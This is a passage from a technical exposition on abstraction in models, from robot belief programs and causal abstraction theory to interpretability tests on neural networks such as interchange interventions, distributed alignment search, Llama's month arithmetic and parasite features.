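The proof assumes that the low-level model describes the real robot correctly. Suppose the sonar is occasionally off by 2 metres, which the model treats as impossible. If the robot tries to move closer but stays at 3 metres, and the sonar measures 1 metre, the robot stops because it wrongly concludes that it is near.

The same reading has a different effect before the first move, when the robot is certain that it is at 3 metres. The model gives a reading of 1 at that distance a likelihood of zero, so every state the robot considers possible now has a weight of zero, and the formula for belief divides by zero. Under Hofmann and Belle's definition, the robot then knows nothing. No later reading can make the weights positive again, so the loop never ends.

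An error in the size of a probability does much less damage. If the sonar is correct only half the time but still never off by more than 1 metre, the same readings rule out the same distances. The robot may need more moves, but it is still near when the program ends. In the lumpable machine, by contrast, changing one probability by one in a million destroyed the grouping. For Markov chains like that one, *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that can identify pairs of states which may be dangerous to merge when the probabilities are not known precisely.

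Hofmann and Belle hope that engineers can replace a robot's sensor and update only the low-level model, without changing the high-level program. Hofmann leaves the general conditions for this to future work. In the wall example, any sonar with a known error limit works, because the robot can keep moving until a reading is low enough.

A sonar with Gaussian noise, a standard model in robotics, would not work because large errors are very unlikely but never impossible, so no reading rules out any distance. The robot never knows that it is near, so goto has no complete run and condition 4 fails. Belle uses Gaussian noise in one example and sets a goal of more than 80% belief instead of certainty. That goal is achievable, but, like the loop that stops at 95%, it doesn't give a high-level action that always succeeds.

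### Shorter traces and human readers

Hofmann and Belle argue that the high-level programs and traces are much easier to understand. Their evidence is that the traces are shorter and contain no failed moves or wrong readings. Their two papers and Hofmann's thesis don't report any tests with users.

A shorter trace such as "goto(near), goto(far)" plausibly helps someone who wants to know what the robot was trying to do, since it shows this directly. But in Sreedharan and colleagues' airport study, people with a simpler model answered faster without being clearly more accurate, so a shorter trace may not improve understanding.

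An owner is also likely to ask questions that can't be answered from the short trace, such as why the robot took so long or why it hit the wall. Answering them requires the moves and readings that the abstraction removed.

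## Causal abstraction: matching what happens when the system is changed

Someone who asks why a robot hit a wall usually wants to know what would have prevented it. To answer, an engineer needs a model that predicts the effects of changing part of the system. Two models can make identical predictions about how a system behaves when left alone but differ in their predictions about those effects.

Suppose a machine overheats on one day in ten, and on those days its warning light comes on and the machine stops. In one model, the heat both switches on the light and stops the machine. In another, the heat switches on the light, and a sensor that detects the light stops the machine. Both models give the same probability to every combination of heat, light and stopping, so we can't distinguish them by observing the machine's ordinary behaviour. But if we unscrew the bulb, the machine still stops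 when it overheats in the first model and keeps running in the second.

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in describing three kinds of question: what an observation implies, what an action would do, and what would have happened if something had been different. Answers to one kind of question generally aren't enough to settle the next.

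### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables have causes outside the model and take their values from a probability distribution. Each endogenous variable has a function that computes its value from other variables. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. If the model has no causal loops, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

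An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves all the other functions alone. For the machine, the only exogenous variable is whether the day is hot, with probability 0.1:

| | Heat stops the machine | The light stops the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Function for the light | light = heat | light = heat |
| Function for stopping | stop = heat | stop = light |
| Chance of stopping, no intervention | 0.1 | 0.1 |
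| Chance of stopping, light forced off | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chance of stopping, light forced on | 0.1 | 1 |

Seeing the light off is different from forcing it off. In both models, an observer who sees the light off on an ordinary day can be certain that the machine is running.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, extended the push-forward condition to interventions. Their definition uses two maps. The abstraction map *h* sends low-level states to high-level states, as before, and a second map ω sends each permitted low-level intervention to a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation if, for every permitted intervention *i* and every set *B* of high-level states,

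*P*_high(*B*, after ω(*i*)) = *P*_low(*h*(*s*) is in *B*, after *i*).

Intervening at the low level and then translating the outcome must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and carrying it out at the high level. The map ω, which translates interventions, must also cover every permitted high-level intervention and preserve order, so if one low-level intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's translation.

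*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the definition with a vote. The 99 voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to advertisements in the same way. A campaign can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model contains every vote, while the high-level model contains only each group's total and the winner. With suitable probabilities, the high-level model gives the right odds for every choice of advertisements. It can't represent bribing a single voter, because fixing one vote doesn't fix any group's total.

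Averages can also work, under a condition that resembles lumpability. Suppose each kilowatt from heater 1 warms room A by 1 degree and room B by 3, while each kilowatt from heater 2 warms both rooms by 2. A kilowatt from either heater adds 4 degrees across the two rooms, so the average warming depends only on the average power. If heater 2 warmed each room by only 1 degree, a kilowatt would raise the average temperature by 2 degrees if it came from heater 1 and by 1 degree if it came from heater 2. Rubenstein and colleagues treat the general case of any number of causes and effects.

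The deterministic condition is a special case. If all the probability is on one context *u*, each intervention has only one outcome, and the two routes must lead to the same state:

*h*(*M*_low(*u*, *i*)) = *M*_high(*h*_U(*u*), ω(*i*)),

where *M*(*u*, *i*) is the state that a model reaches in context *u* after intervention *i*, and *h*_U translates contexts. This is the step-then-abstract condition from the counter, with an intervention in place of a step.

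### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern consider exact transformation too permissive and propose a series of stricter definitions:

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | the distributions match under every permitted intervention |
| Uniform transformation | for every low-level distribution over contexts, some high-level distribution makes them match |
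| Abstraction | in addition, *h* determines ω, and every high-level state and context has a low-level counterpart |
| Strong abstraction | in addition, the permitted interventions include every high-level intervention and every low-level one that *h* can translate |
| Constructive abstraction | in addition, each high-level variable summarizes its own separate cluster of low-level variables |

The first problem is that a conveniently chosen distribution can hide any mismatch between two models. Suppose a model of a thermostat and a model of a chess game each have one context with probability 1, and the only permitted intervention is doing nothing. If we map every state of the thermostat to the actual state of the game, and every state of the game to the actual state of the thermostat, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Requiring a match for every low-level distribution rules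 this out. Beckers and Halpern prove that this requirement is equivalent to the deterministic condition holding in every context.

The choice of ω can also hide a mismatch between models. Suppose that lamp A controls lamp B in one model, while the lamps are independent in another. If the first model allows only interventions that set A, and the second allows only interventions that set both lamps to the same state, ω can pair these interventions. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, even though A affects B only in the first.

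Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from *h*. They take all the low-level states compatible with an intervention and translate them with *h*. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention translates to setting those variables to those values. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes the group's total, so it has a translation. Fixing one vote to "yes" only rules out a total of zero, so it has no translation.

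Strong abstraction can be too strict a requirement. In one example, the low-level variables are an object's mass, speed and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because the speed and height can be anything. The derived ω therefore maps this intervention to no intervention at the high level. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies, so the strong definition fails. The weaker definition holds if the permitted interventions set all three low-level variables together.

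In a constructive abstraction, the high-level model leaves out variables that belong to no cluster. Beckers and Halpern expected this type to be the most common in practice and conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Beckers and Halpern did not specify the conditions, so these examples show that some are necessary but don't refute the conjecture outright.

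### Total cholesterol

Replacing variables with their sum can make an intervention ambiguous. Cholesterol comes mainly in two forms: LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which researchers believe lowers it. Suppose a researcher keeps only their sum, and a doctor wants to know what happens if a patient's total becomes 200. Two diets can both achieve this. As a crude risk score, take LDL minus HDL:

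| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Diet B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Both diets translate to the same high-level intervention, so the high-level model has to give them the same risk. The model fails for the same reason as the bell grouping: one high-level input would need two different outputs. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) works through a version with only two levels of each type of cholesterol. In that version, the same person develops heart disease under one setting but not the other, although total cholesterol is the same in both.

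A researcher who only observes people may not notice the problem. The push-forward distribution correctly gives the share of people with a total of 200 who have heart disease, but that share depends on how much LDL and HDL those people have. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) suggests that this ambiguity partly explains a historical dispute about whether a high-cholesterol diet was good or bad for the heart. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that studies based on total cholesterol often have conflicting results.

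One solution is to keep LDL and HDL separate, and another is to limit what "set the total to 200" can mean. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how each high-level intervention works at the low level. The error from using the total is small if the only permitted diets have similar effects on LDL and HDL, and larger if any diet is permitted.

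### Approximate abstraction

Even a well-chosen high-level model is rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a model of El Niño that Krzysztof Chalupka, Eberhardt and others learned in 2016 from maps of wind and sea temperature. The model was informative about how wind patterns affect temperature patterns, but its predictions were only approximately right.

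Their worst-case error is the largest distance between the results of the two routes:

max over *i* and *u* of *d*(*h*(*M*_low(*u*, *i*)), *M*_high(*h*_U(*u*), ω(*i*))),

where *d* is a distance between high-level states. They choose the translation of contexts, *h*_U, that makes this maximum as small as possible. The error is zero exactly when the high-level model is an abstraction. The modeller has to choose *d*, and someone who cares about one variable more than another can give it more weight.

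When contexts have probabilities, the error can instead be the average distance over contexts, still under the worst intervention. If large mistakes are the main concern, the error can be the probability that the distance exceeds a threshold.

Taking the worst low-level intervention can be needlessly pessimistic. Superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring the average to 70°F, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level way to carry out a high-level intervention. The error for each high-level intervention is then an average over these low-level ways and over contexts, and the overall error is the largest of these averages.

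In the cholesterol example, suppose the two diets are the only options and 90% of patients with a target of 200 follow diet A. The best prediction depends on which error matters:

| Predicted risk score | Worst-case error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

The second prediction is better for a clinic that keeps using the same mix of diets. If the clinic moves everyone to diet B, the average error of that prediction rises from 10 to 100, even though the human body still works the same way.

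The total error also depends on where the approximation is made. Replacing an exact high-level abstraction with an approximation that is off by at most α gives a total error of at most α. If the low-level model is approximated first, the abstraction map may magnify the error. For example, an error of a tenth of a degree in the temperature of water near freezing can change the high-level state from "ice" to "liquid".

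### Partial models and a common rule

Scientists often have several detailed models that each describe part of a larger system. In an example from Schooltink and Zennaro, someone wants a coarse model of hunting, predators, deer and squirrels in a forest. One existing model covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. The whole coarse model can't be an abstraction of either one, because the first has no predators and the second has no hunting.

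Schooltink and Zennaro drop the requirement that every high-level variable have a low-level counterpart. Their causal embeddings map each detailed model into the part of the coarse model it covers, so researchers can combine datasets that record different species at different levels of detail.

They also measure the error separately for observations and interventions. For each choice of causes and effects, they compare the distributions from the two routes and take the largest difference. The observational error between the two models of the warning light is zero. If we measure distance by the difference in probability, the error under interventions is 0.9, because forcing the light on stops the machine with probability 0.1 in one model and 1 in the other.

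*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, to express many definitions of causal abstraction as one rule. Translating the inputs and then answering a high-level question must give the same result as answering the corresponding low-level question and then translating the answer. The rule covers exact transformation, constructive abstraction and the tests that researchers use on neural networks. It can also relate a quantum circuit to an ordinary causal model.

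Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways to pair low-level and high-level questions. An upward abstraction maps particular low-level interventions, such as setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50, to high-level ones. A downward abstraction maps a general high-level question, such as how setting total cholesterol affects the heart, to a low-level question about setting LDL and HDL. Researchers usually present causal abstractions in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental for many of them.

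Their framework also gives a stricter definition than constructive abstraction, which only compares the results of interventions on the model as a whole. The stricter definition requires every high-level mechanism to match a combination of low-level mechanisms, as when a separate small neural network carries out each step of an algorithm. Lorenz and Tull characterize which clusters of variables meet this condition, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

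### Swapping internal states in a neural network

Researchers know the low-level causal model of a neural network completely. Its variables are the values of the network's units, the weights determine its functions, and a researcher with access to the network can set any unit to any value. But researchers usually lack a short algorithm that describes what the network computes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for closing this gap.

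A network may not use a quantity that can be read from its internal state, just as the warning light may indicate heat without stopping the machine. To test whether the network uses the quantity, researchers use interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's state on one input with the same part of its state on another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and the hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. The test has three steps:

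1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the part of its state that supposedly holds *S*. According to the hypothesis, this part encodes 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the same part with the recorded one.
3. Let the run finish. The hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12, while the normal answer is 6.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but other hypotheses predict the same output. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than the matching number in (1, 2, 3), so swapping the sum of any two of them adds 6. A less regular input separates the possibilities:

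| What the swapped part holds | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (4, 6, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 18 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 21 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap of *S*. If this accuracy is 100%, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on those pairs. Researchers disagree about what a high accuracy shows about the network's own algorithm.

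The alignment map specifies where the network encodes each high-level variable. A single variable can be encoded across several units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network in which two units compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, with negative results set to 0. The inputs are 0 or 1. If they are equal, both units are 0; otherwise one unit is 1 and the other is 0. The high-level variable "the inputs are equal" therefore corresponds to the two units having the same value. The rest of the network uses only their sum, so it doesn't matter which unit is 1.

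### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

In a large network, a high-level variable may be spread over thousands of neurons that also encode other things. A two-neuron example shows why swapping whole neurons can fail. Suppose the adding network stores *S* along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and *c* along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), and outputs *S* + *c*.

| State of the two neurons | *S* | *c* | Output |
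|---|---|---|---|
| on (1, 2, 3): (−0.6, 4.2) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| on (4, 5, 6): (0.6, 10.8) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| first neuron swapped: (0.6, 4.2) | 3.72 | 2.04 | 5.76 |
| second neuron swapped: (−0.6, 10.8) | 8.28 | 6.96 | 15.24 |
| only the direction for *S* swapped: (3, 9) | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Neither neuron holds *S* by itself, but after a suitable rotation of the axes, one coordinate is *S* and the other is *c*. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced in 2023, learns such a rotation:

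1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a variable *S*, and chooses a place in the network and a number *k* of directions that may encode it.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the correct output after a swap of *S*.
3. The search starts with a guess for *R*, a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1.
4. For each pair, it swaps only the part of the state that lies along those directions: new state = *x*_base + *R*(*R*ᵀ*x*_source − *R*ᵀ*x*_base).
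5. The network finishes its run from the new state. The search measures how far the output is from the one the algorithm supplied, and adjusts *R* to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After repeating this many times, the researcher measures the interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In the example, the formula adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, 4.2), which gives (3, 9). The search finds where a variable might be, but someone still has to propose the algorithm.

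### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these methods to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, so Llama might move six places around a circle of twelve and land on February. Or it might convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answer, but only the second produces 14 as an intermediate step.

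Llama's mistakes were already evidence against the circle, because on a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing June. For offsets of up to 24 months, Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of questions when the answer went past December.

The researchers searched separately in months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition for three variables: the starting concept (such as August), the offset and the answer. For each task, they used 4,096 pairs of questions that Llama had answered correctly, 3,584 to train the search and 512 to test it. In one test, they took "October" from a question about six months after October and inserted it into a question about two months after April, which should change the answer to December.

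The clearest results were around a block of neurons in layer 18, where at most 16 of the state's 4,096 dimensions were enough to hold each variable:

| Task | Starting concept, before the block | Offset, before the block | Answer, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

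After the block, the accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the block combines the two inputs. The lower figures for addition may mean that Llama begins to combine the numbers before the block. These results fit both hypotheses, because an algorithm that moves around a circle also has to combine a month with an offset.

Swapping states between tasks distinguishes between the hypotheses. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. At layer 18, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks, and for months they worked about as often as Llama answers correctly without a swap.

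The opposite swap inserts the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, which should produce 14 if Llama has computed 6 + 8. These swaps produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March but led to different numbers, so the state held more than a position on a circle of twelve.

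Llama does use circles, but they match the decimal system rather than the calendar. The researchers found directions in its internal state that track a sum's position in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, the cycle of 10 gives the last digit, and the cycle of 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. They found these directions using only addition problems, then used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked well on average but mostly failed for some questions, and they had to make the signals ten times as strong.

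They traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

The evidence for weekdays is less clear. The results of the swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while changing the answer through the decimal circles worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. The 28 neurons still matter for questions about weekdays.

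The study covers one language model, Llama, and only questions that count forwards, so Llama may handle "four months before July" differently. Even when Llama got the month wrong, swaps into addition problems recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to happen in the last step of the proposed algorithm, when later layers turn the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how those layers do this.

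## When a matching causal abstraction explains too little

An algorithm can correctly predict the result of every swap between a network's internal states and still describe steps that the network never takes. Suppose a network stores *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate neurons and adds all three at once. We can repeat the earlier test by copying neuron values from a run on (4, 6, 11) into a run on (1, 2, 3). Copying the first two gives 13, which fits an algorithm that starts with *a* + *b*. Copying the first and third gives 17, which fits one that starts with *a* + *c*, and copying the last two gives 18, which fits one that starts with *b* + *c*. All three algorithms reach an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, although the network never adds just two of the numbers.

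Each algorithm is a correct abstraction, because anyone who knows *a* + *b* and *c* can predict the output. The three conflict only as descriptions of what the network computes first. Maxime Méloux and others showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and proves a much stronger result.

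### Any algorithm for the same task

The search that found Llama's months used rotations, which are linear alignment maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible function from a layer's state to a new list of coordinates. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

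1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Two different inputs never lead to the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

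Texts and digital images meet the first assumption. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost certainly meets the second. The third can fail in theory, but earlier work suggests that language models can produce practically every output.

The proof constructs an alignment map that works like a lookup table. The map first gives each state the network can reach a new list of coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the state. This is possible because the reachable states are countable and the real numbers are not. If we assign one coordinate to the algorithm's first variable, that coordinate determines the whole input, so it determines *a* + *c* just as well as *a* + *b*.

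A swap then combines one coordinate from, say, (4, 6, 11) with the others from (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused state of the network. The coordinates identify the two inputs used in the swap, and therefore determine the algorithm's output. If the algorithm starts with *a* + *b*, the map translates the combination into a state that makes the network output 13, and if it starts with *a* + *c*, into one that makes the network output 17. Uncountably many states produce each output, so there are always unused ones left. The proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry the information forward.

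The network contributes almost nothing to this match except its ability to produce every output, because the map already contains all the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Matching untrained networks

To find out what maps can learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a small reversible neural network. In their first task, a network receives four groups of numbers and must decide whether the statements "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" are both true or both false. Networks trained on this task were right more than 99% of the time.

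With linear maps, algorithms that compute one or both of these equalities fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers. A researcher might take this as evidence about where the network stores the equalities. With the flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

One algorithm, whose intermediate variable was a copy of the first group, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map, about what guessing would achieve. Further tests suggested that the network retained the first group but the maps were too small to use it. The experiments reached high accuracy only for some algorithms, so the claim about any algorithm rests on the theorem.

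The second task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task.

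The largest model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, while a linear map did so only after training was complete. The fifth assumption fails for the untrained models, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Since the untrained models can't do the task, the maps must have learned to do part of it.

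One clear sign of this was that the flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who base their account of computation on causal abstraction, argue that questions about what a system computes are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. By that standard, a map that works only for familiar names explains little. The lookup table in the proof explains even less, because nobody can build it without already knowing the algorithm's output for every swap. It is harder to say how far a map must generalize, since the flexible map did work on new sentences with familiar names.

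### What a linear map assumes

A linear map can't act as a lookup table, because the same matrix has to handle every input. The theorem therefore no longer applies if alignment maps must be linear. But this restriction relies on the assumption that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Swapping whole neurons relies on the stronger assumption that each variable has its own neurons.

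A network could instead, for instance, represent "yes" by a pair of numbers far from zero and "no" by a pair close to zero, whatever direction the pair points in. No rotation puts that answer into a single coordinate. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings, including one study of recurrent networks that store sequences. A linear search could miss a variable encoded non-linearly and lead a researcher to reject the right algorithm.

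Linear maps can't settle whether the hypothesis is true either, because any result obtained with them already depends on it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that it holds for the largest Pythia model, because the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

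The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while a flexible one may find variables that the network doesn't use, and there is no principle for deciding how much flexibility to allow. The paper that names this dilemma recommends using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise studying how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex.

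### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Its example begins with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man (−1) or a woman (1) and has no effect on anything else. Suppose the model also has a direction that controls the verb, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". The state, written as (neuron, direction), is then (−1, −1) for "the man" and (1, −1) for "the woman", and the model produces "is" for both.

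| What we swap from "the woman" into "the man" | New state | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, −1) | is |
| the gender neuron | (1, −1) | is |
| the direction halfway between gender and verb | (0, 0) | undecided |
| gender, written along both directions | (1, 1) | are |

In the last row, a linear map measures the difference in gender, which is 2, and adds 2 × (1, 1) to the state. The result looks like evidence that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model contains no such connection. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The alignment map links a direction that distinguishes the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that changes the output.

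A rotation can't amplify a difference in this way, because it has to read and write along the same direction. But it can still produce a parasite feature if the inputs are far enough apart. If the gender neuron took the values −2 and 2, the halfway swap would give (0, 1), and the verb would be "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove general conditions under which linear maps and rotations can create such matches. The printed theorems omit a necessary condition, that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. Without this condition, swapping between two sentences about women leaves the verb as "is", while the algorithm requires "are".

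### How a false carry passed the test

The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In Pythia-1b, such a map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, another made the topic of a sentence control the model's judgement of its tone. The researchers trained it so that swapping the topic from a sentence about a breakfast into one that praised a concert would push the answer towards "negative". On average, the map multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other one by 37, even for words that had not appeared in training. The flexible maps had failed when tested on new words, but this map passed, so that test was not enough to expose the parasite feature.

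Nobody would seriously propose either of these as an explanation, but the next case comes from an established interpretability benchmark. Llama gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and the benchmark's hypothesis is that a model that does such sums has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found it with high accuracy.

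Two further tests suggest that Llama does not use the carry signal identified with the maps. First, other maps of the same kind could make the carry signal change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy, including numbers such as 7 that no sensible method of addition would add for a carry. Second, removing the two dimensions identified with the map reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. By contrast, setting the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified to zero made the same model fail most addition problems.

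Neither test is conclusive. Language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so a small loss doesn't prove that a part is unused. And Llama may still represent the carry in a non-linear form that these maps can't isolate.

Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in all four tasks they describe, but they designed three of those tasks to contain one. They expect the problem to be widespread, though their experiments don't show how often ordinary studies report a parasite feature by mistake. For gender and verbs, the more flexible maps had a stronger effect than rotations in Qwen2-1.5b, but about the same effect in GPT-2 Medium.

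The proposed checks can help detect the problem but don't fix it. Besides removing the dimensions and trying absurd variants, a researcher can move the network's state around the two-dimensional space and record the output at each point. For a real feature, such as the link between a plural subject and a plural verb, ordinary inputs lie in the regions that produce their outputs. For the parasite features, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the space, while the output changed along the other.

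Researchers don't agree on when such a match is false. Aleksandar Makelov and others described a related illusion in 2024, in which one of the two directions has no effect on later layers. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a genuine representation may also extend partly into directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues call a match false if its two directions are causally unrelated, but they define this only informally. The definition is easy to apply to gender and verbs, but carrying does affect the tens digit, so whether that match is false depends on the extra tests.

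### Testing the metrics on known systems

It is hard to check whether a metric accepts only correct explanations of a language model, because nobody knows the correct explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems that people already understand, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a small transformer compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, the researchers built a correct high-level model and some broken versions of it.

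Many metrics compare only ordinary behaviour, sensitivity to inputs or the information that a system's states contain. None of these reliably separated correct models from broken ones. The causal metrics did better overall, but they differed in six tests designed to expose particular errors:

| Metric | Errors detected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | 2 |
| Causal abstraction error, ignoring omitted parts | 4 |
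| Causal abstraction error, full version | 6 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so it can miss a mistake in an intermediate variable. Méloux and colleagues introduce the causal abstraction error, which can also compare intermediate variables. Like the worst-case error of Beckers and colleagues, it measures the distance between the results of the two routes, but it averages that distance over sampled contexts and interventions instead of taking the maximum.

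The full version also intervenes on parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation of a lamp mentions only its switch, but a second wire, which normally carries no current, can also turn the lamp off. No experiment with the switch will reveal the wire. If we force a current through it and the lamp goes out, we know the explanation should have included the wire.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken models. Rarer errors take more tests to find: an error that shows up half as often takes about twice as many. If an explanation is wrong for one input in a hundred, the chance that 300 random tests miss every such case is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

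The results are less informative about large trained networks. The only neural network among the ten systems was the compiled transformer, and all the high-level models were deterministic. The same team chose the systems, the errors and the winning metric. The team suggests that later versions include systems from other researchers and perhaps blind tests.

The researchers also wrote the abstraction maps by hand. They acknowledge that their metric evaluates a given map and can't by itself rule out one made complicated enough to pass, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma about flexible maps.

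### Putting bounds on a score

Even a suitable metric gives only an estimate when researchers test a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach valid bounds to such estimates. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher tests *n* random cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average differs from the true one by at most

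√(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)).

Feucht and colleagues used 512 test pairs for each task. If those were a random sample, the margin for one accuracy figure would be 6 percentage points at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). Choosing the best of many results requires a wider margin. Someone who tests 32 layers and reports only the best one can divide δ by 32, which widens the margin to just over 8 points.

The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when the results look good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so a researcher can stop at any time.

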